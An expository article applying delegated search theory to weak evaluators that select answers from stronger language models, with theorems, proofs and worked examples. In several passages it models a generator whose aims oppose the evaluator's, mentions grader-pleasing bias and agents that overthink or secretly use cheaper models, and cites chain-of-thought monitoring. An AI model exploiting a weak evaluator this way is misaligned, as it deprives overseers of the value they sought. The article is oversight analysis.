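# Delegated search theory and weak evaluators that select from stronger generators

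## What delegated search models describe and how they apply to language models

Delegated search theory, a branch of economics and theoretical computer science, studies the common situation in which one party searches for options and another party, whose interests may differ, can only accept or reject what the first proposes. For example, companies design a merger and a regulator rules on it, or a division proposes an investment and the chief executive approves or rejects it.

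Users of large language models are often in the regulator's position. The model that writes an answer may be more capable than whatever checks it, which could be a smaller and cheaper model, a person with little time, or a reward model (a model trained to give answers a numerical score). *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants another company's in-car assistant to suit its own customers. The manufacturer cannot change the underlying model, but it can ask for several answers and use the feedback it has collected from drivers to pick one.

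No paper seems to have derived directly from delegated search theory how much selection of this kind can achieve when the party that selects could not have written the answers itself. The theorems concern abstract parties with fixed payoffs, and the evidence on language models comes mostly from experiments unrelated to the theory. Any conclusion that connects the two is therefore an inference, and it is only as good as the match between the two settings.

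### The basic model

Economists call the two parties the principal and the agent. Here the principal is the *evaluator*, which decides whether to use an output, and the agent is the *generator*, which finds or produces outputs.

The delegated search model closest to sampling from a language model comes from Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. The generator draws *n* candidates independently from a probability distribution over possible solutions. Each candidate is worth an amount *x* to the evaluator and an amount *y* to the generator. The generator sees every candidate and both of its values, then shows the evaluator only one, the *proposal*. If the evaluator accepts, it receives the proposal's *x* and the generator receives its *y*. If the evaluator rejects, both receive zero. A generator that proposes a solution it never found suffers a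 loss, so it has no incentive to do so. The model doesn't allow payments, so the evaluator cannot offer a bonus for a better proposal.

The evaluator's only tool is therefore an *acceptance rule*, the set of proposals it says in advance that it will accept. The simplest rule is a *threshold*, which accepts every proposal whose *x* is at least a fixed number. More complex rules also depend on *y*, if the evaluator can observe it. The generator knows the rule and proposes the candidate with the highest *y* among those the rule accepts.

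Suppose the generator draws three candidates, each worth *x* to the evaluator and *y* to the generator, with values (*x*, *y*) of (2, 9), (7, 5) and (10, 1). If the evaluator accepts anything, the generator proposes (2, 9) and the evaluator gets 2. If the evaluator accepts only candidates with *x* of at least 6, the generator proposes (7, 5) and the evaluator gets 7. A threshold of 9 leaves only (10, 1), and the evaluator gets 10. But the evaluator has to set the threshold before the generator draws the candidates. If the last candidate were (4, 1) instead, no candidate would meet a threshold of 9 and the evaluator would get zero, while with a threshold of 6 it would still get 7.

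The unlucky draw also shows why the theory needs *commitment*, the evaluator's ability to bind itself to its rule. If the threshold is 9 and the generator proposes the candidate worth 7 anyway, accepting gives the evaluator 7 and rejecting gives it nothing, so the evaluator does better by accepting. A generator that expects this will ignore the threshold, even in the lucky case where it has a candidate worth 10.

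Kleinberg and Kleinberg measure a rule against a *full-information benchmark*, the expected value of the best candidate if the evaluator could see and judge all of them:

E[max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)]

A rule's *guaranteed share* is the fraction of this benchmark that it achieves in the worst case. Researchers call the corresponding loss the delegation gap.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, within their model, an evaluator gains nothing by asking for a report or a list instead of a single proposal. Any more elaborate procedure has a set of outcomes it can end in when the generator plays its best strategy. An evaluator that accepts a single proposal exactly when it is in that set gets the same result, because the generator can directly propose the outcome it would otherwise have steered towards. The proof assumes that the evaluator can recognise which proposals belong to the set.

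The same paper has a second version of the model, in which investigating an option reduces the generator's payoff. Both parties know all the options and what each would be worth, but neither knows which ones are feasible. This version is closer to a system that spends computing time on one approach after another, although the version with *n* free draws is easier to compare with language models.

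### Where the theory comes from

The theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 article. In his model, only the agent observes the state of the world. The agent then chooses a number, such as a price or a budget, within limits the principal has set. Holmström found that a principal should give wider limits to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own, which later authors named the ally principle.

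In that model every action is always possible, and only the agent knows which one suits the circumstances. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) assumed instead that a finite set of projects is available and that only the agent knows what is in it. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in the working paper of the same title that a problem in competition policy prompted the change. Firms choose which mergers to propose from a wider pool, and they choose based on profit. A regulator who wants to maximise total welfare may therefore do better to block every merger that harms consumers, even though some of those mergers would raise total welfare, because a firm with a better merger available will then propose it. The drawback is that if a firm has no alternative, the rule can block a merger that would have raised total welfare.

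Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best possible rule, as most economists in the field have done, and such rules are often intricate. Kleinberg and Kleinberg used nearly the same model and asked how much of the benchmark a simple rule could secure. Computer scientists have since extended the model, for example to several competing agents and to principals who must pay to inspect a proposal. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) gives an annotated list.

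### Open sampling and delegation

The most common way to select among a language model's outputs is *best-of-N*. The model generates *N* answers to the same prompt, a score function rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The score function may be a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the method needs only samples and leaves the generator unmodified, so it suits customers who access a model through a restricted interface.

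Best-of-N is a form of *open sampling*, in which the evaluator sees all *N* outputs and the sampler does not choose among them. Nobody makes a proposal, so there is no strategic selection for an acceptance rule to limit. If every answer's score equalled its true value *x*, best-of-N would always return the best candidate and match the full-information benchmark. Any shortfall from that benchmark is therefore due to errors in the scores.

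*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies search theory to language models. It treats each generation as a box that takes compute to open and holds a reward of unknown size, as in the classic Pandora's box problem from economics. The paper's algorithm learns when to stop opening boxes. In tests on two standard datasets, it matched the performance of ordinary best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer generations on average. The paper does not model delegation, because the boxes have no interests of their own.

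In *delegation*, the generator searches privately and shows one result. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fit this description fairly well. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, they consider multiple approaches in "reasoning tokens" (units of text) that customers pay for but cannot view in the programming interface. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes Google's Deep Think mode as exploring several hypotheses in parallel. In both cases, the user receives an answer but cannot see the lines of thought the model abandoned.

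Some systems merge their candidates, which the theory does not cover. *OPE* (2026), a paper on parallel reasoning, divides earlier methods into those that score or compare finished attempts and pick one, and those that combine all the attempts into a new answer. *ParaThinker* (2025) is in the second group. Its model writes several separate reasoning paths for one question, then generates a final answer conditioned on the question and all the paths, so the result may match none of them. For a user this is still delegation, because the generator weighs the alternatives itself.

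Whether a setup counts as open sampling or delegated search also depends on whose position one takes. Suppose a company runs best-of-N on its own servers with its own reward model and sends the customer only the winner. This is open sampling for the company, but the customer is in the position of a regulator reviewing a proposed merger, because the customer sees one answer and cannot tell what the company passed over.

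The degree of privacy in the search also varies. Developers can sometimes read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An evaluator with that access has more information than the theory assumes, though a record of the model's reasoning is not a list of its candidates and their values.

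### Two meanings of "weak"

An evaluator can be weak because it cannot find good options or because it cannot judge them. Most of the disagreement about weak evaluators arises because authors have different kinds of weakness in mind.

Mathematics offers a clear case of an evaluator that can verify a solution it could not have found. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A Lean checker cannot discover such a proof, but it can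 verify one without any information about how many attempts failed first or what the system that produced it was trying to do.

Shopping agents show the opposite weakness: they can choose badly even when they don't have to search. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and asked AI models to choose among eight products, with all the relevant information on one page. In some trials the listings were identical except that one had a slightly lower price or a slightly better rating. GPT-4.1 still missed the cheapest item about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small. When one product was rated just 0.1 higher than the rest, the failure rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7 percent for GPT-4o. The models also favoured certain positions on the page, and telling them to ignore position did not significantly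 reduce the effect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer releases made fewer errors, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment does separate choosing from finding, because the models made these errors with every option already in front of them.

In the classic models, the evaluator's only limitation is that it cannot find options itself. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project. Kleinberg and Kleinberg let the evaluator observe *x* for any proposal, and in some versions *y* too. The models still allow for uncertainty, since *x* can be an expected value when nobody yet knows how a project will turn out. But Armstrong and Vickers require both parties to have the same information about the project when it is chosen. That condition fails when a language model writes a legal memorandum for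 a customer who has far less legal information than the model.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a paper in organisational economics, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information. An evaluator that cannot judge a generator's proposals keeps the formal authority to reject them, but its decisions either follow what the generator selects to show or are close to guesswork.

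### How the theory maps onto language models

The table sets each element of the basic model beside its nearest counterpart.

| Element of the theory | Counterpart with language models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, the number of candidates | The *N* answers in best-of-N, or the approaches a model considers before it answers | The evaluator chooses *N* in open sampling, but a user cannot count the approaches in a private search. Later approaches may build on earlier ones, so they are not independent draws |
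| *x*, the value to the evaluator | Whether an answer is correct, or how useful it is | In the theory both parties know *x*. A reward model only estimates it, and a language model can be wrong about its own answers |
| *y*, the value to the generator | What training rewarded, or what earns the provider money | A model may have no stable aims, only a tendency to put forward one kind of answer |
| Proposal | The answer the user sees | It may merge several candidates. It may also be a solution that does not work, at no cost to the generator |
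| Acceptance rule | A minimum score, a set of software tests, or a reviewer's instructions | The generator may not know the rule, or may have met it only indirectly, in training |
| Commitment | A program that applies a fixed rule | A person can relent, and a user who rejects one answer can simply ask for another |
| Zero after a rejection | No answer, or the evaluator's own weaker answer | The fallback may be worth a good deal, and its worth varies from one question to the next |
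| Full-information benchmark | The best of the *N* answers by true value; for right-or-wrong questions, the chance that at least one is right | Researchers can measure it only where they already know the right answers |

The hardest entry to fill is *y*. For a firm that proposes a merger, *y* is profit. For a language model, *y* could be several things, each leading to different predictions. It could be the interest of the company that runs the model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent whose pay depends on the number of tokens has reason to be verbose, overthink simple problems, or secretly use a cheaper model. The paper's solution is to link payments to results, which the basic model of delegated search excludes, but the conflict of interest is the same. An operator could also give the model an explicit aim, in which case *y* is known. Allouah and colleagues told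 an AI agent to rewrite a product's description so that AI shoppers would buy it, which made *y* sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

A third reading is that *y* is whatever training has taught the model to prefer, such as answers that graders tend to like. The generator's interests may then be close to the evaluator's on most questions and diverge on those where the grader was easy to please. This reading also makes open sampling a less clear-cut case, because the sampler still does not choose among its *N* outputs, but training may have biased all of them in the same direction.

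The threshold guarantee of Kleinberg and Kleinberg holds for any non-negative *y*, so an evaluator who relies on it does not need to know the generator's objective. The guarantee does require the generator to propose an acceptable candidate whenever it has one. A profit-seeking firm will do so, because a rejected merger earns nothing. A language model might not, because it may fail to identify which of its candidates is acceptable.

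The benchmark assumes perfect judgement, so an evaluator that works from estimated scores may be unable to reach it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, however much computation a selection method uses, the best reward it can achieve is limited by the generator's *coverage*, meaning how likely the generator is to produce high-quality answers, and by the reward model's mean squared error. In delegated search theory, the distribution of *x* is similar to coverage, but the basic model has no term for the evaluator's error.

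### Three views of weak evaluators

Conclusions about what a weak evaluator can do depend on assumptions about how well it judges proposals. The most optimistic view is that an acceptance threshold protects it well enough. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that an evaluator who can judge proposals secures at least half of the full-information benchmark, however far the generator's interests diverge from its own. A more cautious view is that the evaluator's errors limit results no matter how many proposals are sampled. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of language models that check other models' answers, found the largest gains for generators of weak to medium strength, because the strongest generators made errors that were harder to detect. A third view is that giving the generator more choice undermines trust. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a generator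 that, with more options, can more easily find one that suits itself at the evaluator's expense. If the evaluator often cannot judge what it is shown and has not committed to a rule, it rejects many proposals that would have benefited both.

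## The view that an acceptance threshold secures about half the value

Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that an evaluator is guaranteed half the full-information benchmark if it can judge proposals, announces a suitable threshold in advance and keeps to it. This is the theory's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to steer a stronger model by selection alone. The guarantee holds even if the generator's preferences are the exact opposite of the evaluator's.

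### The theorem

The full-information benchmark is E[*x*\*], where *x*\* is the highest value of *x* among the generator's *n* candidates. Theorem 4 in the paper has three parts, and stronger assumptions give larger shares of this benchmark.

| What the theorem assumes | Acceptance rule | Guaranteed share of E[*x*\*] |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how *x* and *y* are related | *x* at least θ, or *x* above θ | 1/2 |
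| *x* and *y* are independent and vary continuously | *x* above θ | 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 |
| The same, and the evaluator also sees *y* | *x* above θ(*y*), a threshold that rises with *y* | (1 − 6/*n*) × 0.745 |

Independence means that a candidate's value to the generator, *y*, carries no information about its value to the evaluator. An evaluator who can also see *y* should then be strict about proposals with a high *y*, because if it rules one out, the generator probably has other acceptable candidates further down its list. A low *y* suggests that the generator had little else to offer, so the evaluator can be lenient.

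The factor 1 − 6/*n* matters when the search is small. With six draws or fewer, the bound guarantees nothing, and it exceeds the simpler bound of 0.632 only with 40 or more draws. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that no rule can guarantee a larger constant in any of the three cases.

To set the one-half threshold, the evaluator needs to know *n* and the distribution of *x*, but nothing about *y*. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that it may matter more to know how hard the generator has searched than how much it stands to gain. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that the guarantee disappears if the evaluator cannot check *x* or does not know the distribution.

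### Why one proposal is enough

The theorem covers only rules for single proposals, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg's Lemma 1 justifies this restriction. The evaluator gains nothing by asking for a list or a report, because the generator can directly propose the solution that its best message would have produced. The generator can't do better under the simpler rule either, because each other solution the rule accepts would have resulted from a message in the original procedure that the generator had already decided not to send.

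*Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extended the lemma to generators that decide what to investigate as they go, and to choices of several items at once.

The lemma depends on the assumption that the generator is penalized only if the evaluator chooses a solution the generator never found. Suppose the evaluator asks for two candidates and promises to take the better one. A generator that wants a candidate worth 2 to be accepted can list it beside an invented one worth 1 without being penalized. An evaluator that can insist on two real candidates, and check both, has more power than the lemma allows for. This may be quite easy to arrange with a language model, since whoever runs the model can sample from it twice.

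### From the generator's preferences to a stopping problem

The proof of the one-half guarantee uses ideas from a gambling problem. A gambler sees a series of random values one at a time. After each one, the gambler must either take it and stop or give it up for good. A prophet who can foresee the whole series takes the highest value. *Prophet inequalities* are theorems about how close the gambler can get to the prophet's value. Krengel and Sucheston showed in the 1970s that the gambler can always expect at least half as much as the prophet, and in 1984 Samuel-Cahn showed that a single fixed threshold is enough to achieve this.

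Delegated search does not look like this, because the generator has all its candidates in hand before it proposes anything. Kleinberg and Kleinberg connect the two problems in four steps:

1. Sort the candidates by *y*, starting with the one the generator likes best.
2. Treat this ranking as an order of arrival. For example, let each candidate arrive at time e^(−*y*), so that a higher *y* means an earlier arrival.
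3. The generator proposes the acceptable candidate with the highest *y*, which is now the first acceptable candidate to arrive.
4. A gambler who takes the first value that passes the same rule therefore ends up with the same candidate.

The three candidates from the earlier example have values (*x*, *y*) of (2, 9), (7, 5) and (10, 1). In descending order of *y*, their values to the evaluator are 2, 7 and 10. A gambler who sees them in that order and has a threshold of 6 passes over the 2 and takes the 7, and the generator would propose the same candidate.

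The order of arrival can depend on the values, since a generator opposed to the evaluator will put the worst candidates first. Many prophet inequalities assume that the order is fixed before the values are drawn, so they don't apply here. The evaluator instead needs a guarantee against what researchers call an *almighty adversary*, which sees every value before it chooses the order. Samuel-Cahn's threshold still secures one half against this adversary. Bechtel and Dughmi turned this into a general method by showing that, for a broad class of "greedy" rules, any share that a gambler can secure against the almighty adversary carries over to delegation.

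### Proof of the one-half bound

To prove this, suppose for simplicity that *x* varies continuously, and let θ be the median of *x*\*, so that the best candidate reaches θ exactly half the time. Let (*x*ᵢ − θ)⁺ be the amount by which candidate *i* exceeds θ, or zero if it falls short.

The benchmark cannot be very large. The best candidate is worth at most θ plus its own excess, and its excess is at most the sum of everyone's:

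E[*x*\*] ≤ θ + Σ E[(*x*ᵢ − θ)⁺]

The evaluator's payoff cannot be very small either. Half the time, at least one candidate qualifies and the generator proposes one, so the evaluator gets at least θ. This contributes at least θ/2 to the evaluator's expected payoff.

The evaluator also gets some of the excess. If candidate *i* is the only one that qualifies, the generator has no choice but to propose it, and the evaluator receives its full value. This requires all the other candidates to fall short. The chance of that is at least the chance that all *n* fall short, which is one half, and because the draws are independent it has nothing to do with how good candidate *i* is. So the evaluator collects at least half of each candidate's expected excess:

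E[payoff] ≥ ½ θ + ½ Σ E[(*x*ᵢ − θ)⁺] ≥ ½ E[*x*\*]

The argument does not use the generator's values *y*. It counts only the minimum acceptable value for the evaluator whenever the generator has a choice, and counts more only when the generator has no choice. If *x* can equal θ with positive probability, there may be no threshold that splits the cases evenly. The theorem mentions both "at least θ" and "above θ" because one of these rules still achieves the bound in that case.

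A threshold other than the median also works. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) uses the value of θ at which the total expected excess equals θ. The benchmark is then at most 2θ. If *P* is the chance that some candidate qualifies, the reasoning above gives the evaluator at least *P*θ from the threshold and (1 − *P*)θ from the excess, which add to θ whatever *P* is.

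### An example with four candidates

Suppose the generator draws four candidates whose values *x* are uniform between 0 and 1, and wants *x* to be as low as possible. The highest of the four averages 0.80, which is the benchmark. If the evaluator accepts anything, it gets the lowest, which averages 0.20.

With a threshold θ, the generator proposes the lowest candidate that qualifies. If *k* candidates qualify, they are spread evenly between θ and 1, and the lowest averages θ + (1 − θ)/(*k* + 1). Averaging over all the possible values of *k*, and counting zero when nothing qualifies, gives an expected payoff of

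θ − θ⁴ + (1 − θ⁵)/5

The evaluator's expected payoff is highest at θ ≈ 0.60, where it is about 0.65, or 82 percent of the benchmark. Announcing this threshold more than triples the evaluator's payoff against a fully hostile generator.

The same calculation for other generators shows how much value the threshold loses when it turns out to be unnecessary. In the table, an opposed generator prefers low *x*, an indifferent one has preferences unrelated to *x*, and an aligned one prefers high *x*.

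| Threshold | Chance that nothing qualifies | Opposed generator | Indifferent generator | Aligned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.631 | 0.703 | 0.775 |
| 0.60 | 13% | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| 0.84 | 50% | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The median threshold from the proof is 0.84. It secures more than half of the benchmark but discards half of all searches, so it is a poor choice in practice. The threshold from Abdi and colleagues is exactly 0.50 and does much better. With it, the evaluator gives up 0.025 if the generator's aims match its own and gains 0.431 if they are opposed. This seems especially useful with language models, where it is often unclear what *y* is or whether the model has stable aims at all.

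A threshold also changes the effect of a larger search. With 100 candidates instead of four, an opposed generator facing no rule can find one worth only 0.01 on average. A threshold of about 0.95 raises the evaluator's expected value to roughly 0.95, out of a possible 0.99.

### Why no rule can guarantee more than half

Bechtel and Dughmi give a much harsher case than the four uniform draws, with only two options. The safe option is always worth 1 to the evaluator, and the generator prefers it. The other option is worth 1/ε with a small probability ε, and otherwise nothing.

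An evaluator that could see both would take the rare prize when it appeared and the safe option the rest of the time, for an expected value of

ε × (1/ε) + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε

The delegating evaluator has to decide in advance whether to accept the safe option. If it does, the generator always proposes that option, and the evaluator gets 1. If it refuses, it gets the prize, worth 1/ε, with probability ε, which also averages 1. An evaluator that could see which options were available would average 2 − ε, so the delegating evaluator's share is 1/(2 − ε). This is 50.3 percent when ε is 0.01, and it approaches one half as the prize gets rarer. The evaluator would like to accept the safe option only when the prize is missing, but it cannot see when that is.

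Kleinberg and Kleinberg give a similar example in which all candidates are drawn from the same distribution. Nearly every candidate is worth about 1, a very few are worth a great deal, and the generator prefers the ordinary ones. With many draws, the evaluator again gets about half the value.

Accepting proposals at random can sometimes help the evaluator. Suppose the generator values the rare prize at 1 − ε and the safe option at 1, for some small ε. The evaluator can announce that it will always accept the prize but accept the safe option only with probability 1 − 2ε. The generator then does slightly better by proposing the prize whenever it has one. If ε is 0.01, the evaluator's expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.97, where the maximum is 1.99. But Bechtel and Dughmi also show that if the prize is worth nothing to the generator, no lottery improves on half the value.

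For language models, these cases suggest that a threshold loses most when much of the value lies in rare, exceptional answers and the language model has a reason to settle for an ordinary one. A request for a novel research idea might fit this description. It follows from the delegated search model that the evaluator gets 100 percent of the benchmark when answers are either right or wrong. If *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the evaluator can accept only correct answers, and every acceptable candidate is as good as the best. The evaluator then gets a correct answer whenever the generator has found one and chooses to propose it. This would apply to a mathematical proof that a computer can check, as long as the checked statement is the one the evaluator cares about.

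### Plans made of several parts

The evaluator often needs a combination of items, such as a team of employees or a portfolio of projects. In the standard extension of the model, the generator proposes a set of items, each party values the set at the sum of its own values for the items, and a constraint limits which sets are possible.

The results are best for constraints called *matroids*, which include "at most five items" and "at most one item from each category". Bechtel and Dughmi guaranteed only a quarter of the benchmark for matroids. In November 2026 Abdi and colleagues raised the guarantee to one half, which is the best possible because one half is the limit even for a single item.

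Their rule may have to forbid some feasible combinations. In the paper's example, the evaluator can take any two of three items. Two are safe and worth 1 each. The third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and the generator likes it least. If the evaluator accepts any pair, the generator proposes the two safe items and the evaluator gets 2. If the evaluator accepts at most one safe item, the generator adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, because any extra item is worth something to the generator. The evaluator then expects 1 + 12/4 = 4, out of a possible 4.75, but one place stays empty three times out of four.

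A budget is a harder constraint, because one expensive item can push out several cheap ones. Budgets are *downward-closed* constraints, a very general class that requires only that every subset of a feasible set is also feasible. The best guarantee for this class was 0.1098 until Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised it to more than 29/70, or about 0.414, in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*. They also proved that no rule can guarantee as much as 0.48105, even if it uses randomness to decide which proposals to accept and the evaluator knows the generator's preferences. Delegation under these constraints is therefore slightly harder than delegating the choice of a single item.

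A simple example with five items and a budget of 3 shows why one half is out of reach for rules without randomness:

| Item | Value to the evaluator | Value to the generator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 a third of the time, else nothing | 3 | 1 |
| B | 9 a third of the time, else nothing | 2 | 2 |
| E | always 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | always 10 | 8 | 3 |
| J | 900 one time in a hundred, else nothing | close to 0 | 3 |

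With full information the evaluator would expect 20.22. With delegation it can never expect more than 10:

- If it accepts C, the generator always proposes C, which is worth 10.
- If it refuses C but accepts A and E together when they are worth 9 + 3, it gets 12 in the third of cases where A is good. In the other cases it can expect at most 9, the average value of J. The total is at most 10.
- If it refuses both, it can get 18 from A and B in the one case in nine where both are good, and at most 9 otherwise. The total is again at most 10.

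The evaluator's share is therefore at most 49.5 percent. A proposal of A and E looks the same whether or not B was also good, so the evaluator cannot tell when it is giving up a better pair.

The rules that achieve 0.414 are complicated. They limit how much any one item can count towards the total, make exceptions for very valuable single items, and sometimes accept a larger set only if the additions are worth enough. Abdi and colleagues prove that a suitable rule always exists and give a procedure that finds it, but make no claim about how long it takes. A single threshold on the total value of the proposal is far simpler and still guarantees 3/10.

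If these results carry over to a language model that assembles a plan, an evaluator should keep a substantial share of the value by scoring the whole plan and rejecting it if the total falls below a fixed threshold. The evaluator could do better by reserving room for ambitious components that the model tends to leave out. Both conclusions are inferences, and they depend on the value of a plan being the sum of the values of its parts. That assumption may be reasonable for a list of research projects to fund, but it is wrong for a proof or computer program in which one faulty step ruins the rest.

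### When searching is costly

The analysis so far assumes that the generator searches for free. The standard model of costly search is the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979. The searcher pays a known amount to open each box and can stop at any time and keep the best prize found.

Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, illustrate the solution with Weitzman's example. Box A contains 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to open. Box B contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and costs 20 to open. It is better to open B first, even though A has the higher average prize and the lower cost. Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*, the number σ at which the expected excess of the prize over σ equals the cost of opening the box. For A this is 70, since the prize exceeds 70 by 30 half the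 time, which averages 15. For B it is 140. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation value, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box. This earns 78 on average, while starting with A earns 75.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's second model, only the feasibility of each option is uncertain. The evaluator scores each option by dividing its investigation cost by its chance of being feasible, then subtracting the result from its value. An option worth 10 that costs 2 to investigate and has a 50% chance of being feasible scores 10 − 2/0.5 = 6. The evaluator approves every option whose score passes a threshold, and the generator investigates the approved options in whatever order it prefers, proposing the first feasible one. The evaluator is again like a gambler who sets a threshold but doesn't control the order, and it secures half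 of the benchmark after search costs. If the generator can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 0.316 of the benchmark.

These results depend on each option having only two possible outcomes. In *Delegated Pandora's Box*, Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) retain a guarantee of one quarter for two-outcome options under matroid constraints, but show that with more varied outcomes the guaranteed share can shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options.

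In their example, each of *n* identical options costs slightly less than 1 to investigate, and both parties bear the cost. An option is worth *n* to the evaluator with probability 1/*n* and, independently, a huge amount *M* to the generator with probability 1/*M*. Each party therefore expects to gain 1 from an option, barely more than the cost. If the evaluator refuses options worthless to it, it removes most of the generator's expected gain, and the generator stops searching. So the evaluator has to accept options worthless to it to get any search. But then the generator keeps opening approved options in the hope of finding *M*, even after finding one worth *n* to the evaluator, and both parties' costs mount. The evaluator ends up with at most about 1.6/*n* of the benchmark.

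If the evaluator pays all the generator's search costs, the generator has no reason to economise, and the guaranteed share can still fall in proportion to *n* to the power −1/4. Bechtel and colleagues show that letting the evaluator decide how to split the cost of each option restores a fixed share for matroids, budgets and several other constraints.

Reasoning models resemble the case in which the evaluator pays for everything, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens. If the analogy holds, the main risk is that the model searches too much at the customer's expense. A model whose training penalised long reasoning would be closer to a generator that bears its own search costs, and a very strict acceptance rule might lead it to stop searching early. Both predictions are inferences, and testing them would require an estimate of how much training makes a model economise on computation.

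### Proposals that cannot wait

The one-half guarantee also assumes that the generator sees all its candidates before it proposes one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where candidates appear one at a time. The generator must propose or discard each candidate before seeing the next, and the search ends with its first proposal.

Their introductory example has two rounds:

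| Round | Candidate | Probability | Value to the evaluator | Value to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | Excellent | 0.25 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | Plain | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Tempting | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |

An evaluator searching for itself would take the excellent candidate if it appeared and otherwise wait for round 2, averaging 5. If it delegates and is willing to accept the tempting candidate, the generator will always wait for round 2, because a one-in-four chance of 16 is worth more to the generator than a certain 3. The evaluator then gets 4. If it refuses the tempting candidate, even though that candidate is worth as much to it as the plain one, the generator will propose the excellent candidate when it appears, and the evaluator gets 4.25.

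With more rounds, the generator's incentive to wait can destroy almost all the value. In the worst case that Braun and colleagues construct, there are *n* rounds, and each candidate is worth 1 to the evaluator with probability 1/*n* and otherwise nothing. The generator's values come in *n* grades, each *n*⁴ times the one below. As long as the evaluator might accept a higher grade later, the generator will wait for it, even if the chance is tiny. The evaluator can prevent this only by refusing those later candidates, which means losing their value too. Of the *n*² combinations of round and grade, it can usefully accept at most 2*n* − 1. Each has a probability of 1/*n*² of producing a good candidate, so the evaluator expects less than 2/*n*. If it searched for itself, it would expect at least 0.63.

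The evaluator can always secure a share of 1/*n* by accepting whatever comes up in the most promising round. If the generator can see *k* rounds ahead, or can make *k* proposals, the guaranteed share rises to the order of *k*/*n*.

The worst case also requires the generator's values to differ by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with *n*. If the highest value is at most α times the lowest, the guaranteed share depends on α and not on the number of rounds. The share falls slowly as α grows, in proportion to log log α / log α, provided the evaluator can see how much the generator gains from each proposal. If the evaluator can't see this and doesn't know the generator's values in advance, the share falls much faster, in proportion to 1/α.

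A language model that works in steps probably faces this problem if it can't return to earlier options. A coding agent that saves each version of a program can compare them all at the end, so its situation is close to the original model, where the guarantee of one half holds. An agent that books travel or negotiates a price may lose an offer by waiting, and a user who accepts or rejects its choices would then be in the weaker position that Braun and colleagues describe.

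The journal version, *Delegated online search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), adds that if the generator's own values take only a few different levels, the evaluator's guaranteed share is on the order of one divided by the number of levels. A generator that values every accepted proposal equally has a single level. It gains nothing by waiting for a different proposal, so the evaluator should be able to keep a fixed share of the value however long the search lasts.

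## The view that the evaluator's errors set a ceiling

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee of half the benchmark holds only if the evaluator can tell what each proposal is worth. Most evaluators of language models can't do this reliably. A set of software tests may pass a faulty program, and a reward model may give a wrong answer a high score. Many machine learning researchers therefore see the evaluator's errors as the main limit on selection and think that generating more candidates cannot remove it.

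The generator in this research has no interests of its own. It draws *N* independent candidates and the evaluator sees all of them, so the results concern open sampling.

### The success formula

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the evaluator accepts or rejects each one. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is correct. The true-accept rate *t* is the probability that the evaluator accepts a correct candidate, and the false-accept rate *f* is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Two further quantities follow:

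- *a* = *tp*, the probability that a candidate is correct and the evaluator accepts it
- *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*), the probability that the evaluator accepts a candidate at all

The evaluator randomly picks one of the candidates it accepts. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that this procedure yields a correct answer.

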